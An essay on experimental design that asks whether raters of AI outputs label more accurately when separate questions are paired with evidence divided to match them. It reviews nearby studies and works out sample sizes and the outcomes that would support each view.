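To find out whether separate questions need divided evidence, researchers have to vary both the questions and the display of evidence in one study and measure label accuracy. A limited search, mostly of papers from 2025 and 2026, found no such study for AI outputs. Some studies in AI evaluation and other fields vary one of the two alongside something else, and their gaps show what a better experiment would need.

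### The nearest studies

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) varied three features of an AI marker's prompt, with three versions of each, making 27 prompts in all. One feature was whether the AI gave a mark directly, worked through the criteria before choosing a mark, or picked a degree class first. The other two were how specific the criteria were and whether the prompt tried to stop marks from bunching in the middle. The study didn't vary the layout of the evidence.

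*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes AI judges that scored each piece of advice on diabetes drugs twice, once against each element of a rubric and once from their own medical knowledge. The rubric supplied new information as well as separate questions, so the comparison can't show which of them changed the scores.

The closest test with people is still Andre and Wickens's 1989 work on cockpit displays. They showed students a set of dials for 1.5 seconds, then asked about either the risk of a stall, which depended on three dials, or the value of one dial. In the second experiment, giving the three relevant dials a shared color made answers about single dials significantly less accurate and improved stall estimates, but not significantly. In the third, students recalled single dials more accurately when each had its own color,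 and stall estimates tended to be better with a shared color (p = .08). The interaction between color scheme and question type was significant in both experiments, in the direction the matching view predicts.

But these experiments had only eight and ten students, and the two questions had different right answers. No group first answered questions about single dials and then combined those answers into a stall estimate. The results therefore show which display suits each question, but not whether separate questions lead to a better overall verdict. The students also didn't know which question they would get until the dials had disappeared, whereas a rater can reread the evidence after seeing the question.

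*Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance* (1989) failed to replicate or generalize a related finding by Wickens and colleagues that merging several readings into one object has an advantage. A bar graph did better if the bars together formed a pattern that directly showed what people needed to know.

*Effects of Appraisal Purpose and Rating Format on Performance Appraisal Accuracy* (Carter-Stuart, 1989) tested a different kind of match, between raters' instructions and the layout of the rating form. Participants observed three workers, with instructions either to form impressions of them or to remember their behavior. They then filled in a form that grouped its questions either by worker or by behavior. Carter-Stuart expected a match to make ratings more accurate, but found no such interaction. Judgments were more accurate with the form grouped by worker,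 even though rating all of one person's qualities together should encourage a halo effect.

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) varied both how often people judged a criminal case and the order in which they read the evidence. The 159 participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and others after each set of four. Among those who judged after every piece, the final estimate averaged 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defence evidence did. Among the others, the order made no significant difference. The order of the same evidence should not change the conclusion, so judging more often seems to have made people more vulnerable to its influence.

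Dividing evidence could also harm an overall verdict. Pennington and Hastie (1992) found that people who judged a legal case once, at the end, built a story from the evidence, while those who judged it block by block adjusted a running estimate. Qiao and Lagnado point out that sorting evidence by issue can break up the story. Neither study scored its verdicts against a gold label.

In the accounting study *The Impact of a Disaggregation Strategy with Supplementary Displays*, Kasingku and Goedono (2017) had students evaluate two divisions of a clothing company with a table, a graph or no extra display. They kept the question format the same and used consensus as a substitute for accuracy. They report more consensus with tables and graphs, but their test statistic is about 6 × 10³⁴, which isn't credible for 152 people. The analysis may have given everyone in a group the same consensus score,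 leaving almost no variation within groups.

### Five groups of raters

A direct test would assign each rater at random to one of the four conditions and keep them there. Switching raters between conditions would need fewer people, but habits could carry over. A rater who has just answered a question about safety may keep checking safety when the question is no longer shown. Raters in *JudgmentBench* (2026) switched in this way, alternating between three evaluations with a rubric and three choices between outputs.

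Each answer would have a sound version and a flawed one, and each rater would see only one of them. The researchers would start with expert-checked answers, then plant errors under each criterion. Krishna and colleagues similarly altered clauses in summaries, but their errors all concerned faithfulness. This test also needs omissions, like the missing emergency warning in the fever reply. An answer that fails only on safety is hard to write because unsafe advice is usually inaccurate or incomplete too, so the researchers should record every criterion that each planted error breaks.

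All raters would end with the same question, "Is this reply acceptable?", and would know from the start that a reply is acceptable only if it is accurate, complete and safe. Raters with separate questions would answer those first. Separate questions normally have the advantage of stopping raters from weighting the criteria in their own ways, and telling everyone the rule removes that advantage. A developer can get the same benefit by stating a rule without changing the form, so crediting it to the form would be misleading. The researchers could also apply the rule to the separate answers by computer, to see whether this gives better labels than the raters' final verdicts.

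The criteria also have to be worded identically. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters chose the better of two outputs for 100 examples. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics generated by Google's Gemini. A 31-point difference could easily hide the effect of dividing the questions. Using several wordings of each question would also be wise, since the marking study limits its conclusions to the exact prompts it used.

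Every rater would see the same passages, with only the grouping changed. If the paragraph on babies under three months appears under both completeness and safety in the divided version, it should also appear twice in the undivided version. Both versions must keep the passages that bear on none of the criteria, at about the same distance from the relevant ones. In the cockpit study, errors were most common when irrelevant dials were an average of 7.7 cm from the relevant ones and least common at 11.3 cm. This pattern disappeared when Andre and Wickens removed the irrelevant dials. A display that moved irrelevant passages farther from the relevant ones could therefore help raters even if its headings were unrelated to the questions.

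A fifth group would test for this problem. These raters would answer the separate questions with the passages in three headed blocks of the usual size, but sorted by something irrelevant, such as the first letter of each passage. If they did as well as the "both" group, and the two groups did better than "questions only", the benefit would come from breaking the text into blocks and not from matching it to the questions. The order of the blocks, and of the passages within them, should vary at random in every condition because of the order effect in the legal study.

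### How many raters the test needs

Suppose raters are right about 75% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) with a 5% two-sided test. The number of independent judgments needed in each condition to detect an interaction is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is accuracy and d is the size of the interaction. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 4 comes from combining four accuracy figures, each with its own random error, in the interaction. With p = 0.75 and d = 0.04, n is about 3,700.

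Detecting a 4-point main effect of separate questions takes about 920 judgments per condition. This effect is the difference between everyone who had separate questions and everyone who didn't, so each side of the comparison averages two groups and the random errors partly cancel. Comparing "questions only" with "neither" uses one group on each side, so detecting a 4-point difference takes about 1,840 judgments per condition.

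These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but one rater's judgments tend to be good or bad together. If each rater judges m items, and the correlation between judgments by the same rater is r, the number of judgments has to rise by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)r

With 28 items per rater, as in much of the DeepMind analysis, and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.35.

| Effect to detect | Independent judgments per condition | Judgments at 28 per rater | Raters per condition |
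|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 4 points | 920 | 2,160 | 77 |
| "Questions only" against "neither", 4 points | 1,840 | 4,320 | 154 |
| Interaction of 4 points | 3,700 | 8,600 | 310 |
| Interaction of 2 points | 14,700 | 34,600 | 1,240 |

The number of raters needed depends heavily on the correlation. Detecting a 4-point interaction would take about 200 raters per condition if the correlation were 0.02 and about 490 if it were 0.10. The researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot before choosing a sample size.

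Five groups of 310 come to 1,550 raters. That is a large sample for this research, but Jain and colleagues averaged 471 people per group in their final round. Large samples don't guarantee a clear answer. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) describes two experiments, with 601 people in total, on whether the task, the scenario and the type of chart affect accuracy, and the first was inconclusive.

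The number of different answers also matters. With 280 answers, each would get about 31 judgments per condition. If the researchers used only 28, they could estimate the effect precisely for those answers and still know little about the effect on others.

Testing the fourth view, that the best format depends on the label, would take even more raters. If half the answers are flawed and the flaws are split evenly among three criteria, each rater sees fewer than five flawed answers per criterion. Detecting a 4-point interaction for omissions alone would then take about 930 raters per condition. With 310 per condition, the trial could reliably detect only interactions of about 7 points or more. The trial should also report accuracy separately for sound and flawed answers, because a format could help raters catch more errors simply by making them reject more answers overall.

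### Percentage points or odds

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how the researchers measure improvement. Suppose separate questions raise accuracy from 60% to 70% with undivided evidence and from 80% to 90% with divided evidence. Both gains are 10 percentage points, so there is no interaction on that measure.

Odds are the number of right labels for each wrong one. Separate questions raise the odds from 1.5 to 2.33 when the evidence is undivided, a ratio of 1.56, and from 4 to 9 when it is divided, a ratio of 2.25. Measured this way, separate questions help more when the evidence is divided.

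There can also be an interaction in percentage points but none in odds. If separate questions multiplied the odds by 1.56 in both cases, they would raise accuracy from 80% to only about 86%, which would give a negative interaction of nearly 4 percentage points.

This is a practical problem because logistic regression, the standard method for right-or-wrong outcomes, works in odds. Jain and colleagues used a version of it. Percentage points are the better scale for label quality, since each point is one more correct label in every hundred. Researchers can still use logistic regression if they convert its estimates to percentages before calculating the interaction.

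Under the strict claim, separate questions have no effect when the evidence is undivided and a positive effect when it is divided, so the interaction is positive on both scales. The weaker claim, that separate questions help *more* when the evidence is divided, can be true on one scale and false on the other.

### Difficulty, time, practice and sorting

The answers should be hard enough to judge that raters' accuracy has room to improve. The clauses in the highlighting test by Krishna and colleagues were too easy. The researchers could use a separate pilot group to choose answers that raters judge correctly about 75% of the time.

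The experiment should also report time per item, because a developer can use any time saved to add raters. In one round of the DeepMind study, individual raters with quotations were right 75.1% of the time on the difficult sentences, while the majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time. If "both" added 4 points but took twice as long as "neither", it might be better to pay for more "neither" judgments. Raters should have no time limit and be paid by the hour, so that they have less reason to rush through the separate questions.

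Practice could shrink any effect, as it did for quotations in the DeepMind study. The researchers should spread experienced raters evenly across the groups, compare early items with late ones, and use new documents for each reply so that raters can't learn where to find the information. They could also bring some raters back weeks later, in the same condition.

Experts should sort the evidence in the first trial, because if matching fails with their sorting, it is unlikely to work with a cheaper method. They should work from the parent's question and the documents without seeing the flawed reply, since otherwise they might put the decisive passage at the top and reveal the error.

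A second trial could have an AI sort the passages under the headings, since few developers can afford experts for every reply. The AI should move passages without deleting any, and the researchers should deliberately put some of the decisive ones under the wrong heading. The raters' accuracy on those replies would show how much they depend on the headings.

### What each result would mean

With 310 raters per group, the margin of error is about 2 points for the difference between two groups and 2.8 points for the interaction. The trial can't prove that an effect is exactly zero. But if the "questions only" and "neither" groups had equal results, that would rule out a gain of more than about 2 points from separate questions alone, which is close enough to the strict claim for most purposes.

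Raters in all five groups have evidence, so the trial can show only whether they also need it to be divided. In the table, "arbitrary" refers to the fifth group, and the percentages are invented.

| View the result would support | Neither | Questions only | Evidence only | Both | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions are enough | 75 | 79 | 75 | 79 | 79 |
| Evidence is enough, if sorted | 75 | 75 | 79 | 79 | 75 |
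| Evidence is enough, in any layout | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Separate questions and divided evidence each help independently | 75 | 79 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Either change can replace the other | 75 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Questions and evidence must match (strict claim) | 75 | 75 | 75 | 79 | 75 |
| Matching adds to the benefit of separate questions (weaker claim) | 75 | 77 | 75 | 81 | 77 |
| A mismatch does harm (proximity compatibility) | 75 | 71 | 71 | 75 | 71 |
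| Separate questions need a tidy layout, not a matching one | 75 | 75 | 75 | 79 | 79 |
| The best format depends on the label | Varies by type of error | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
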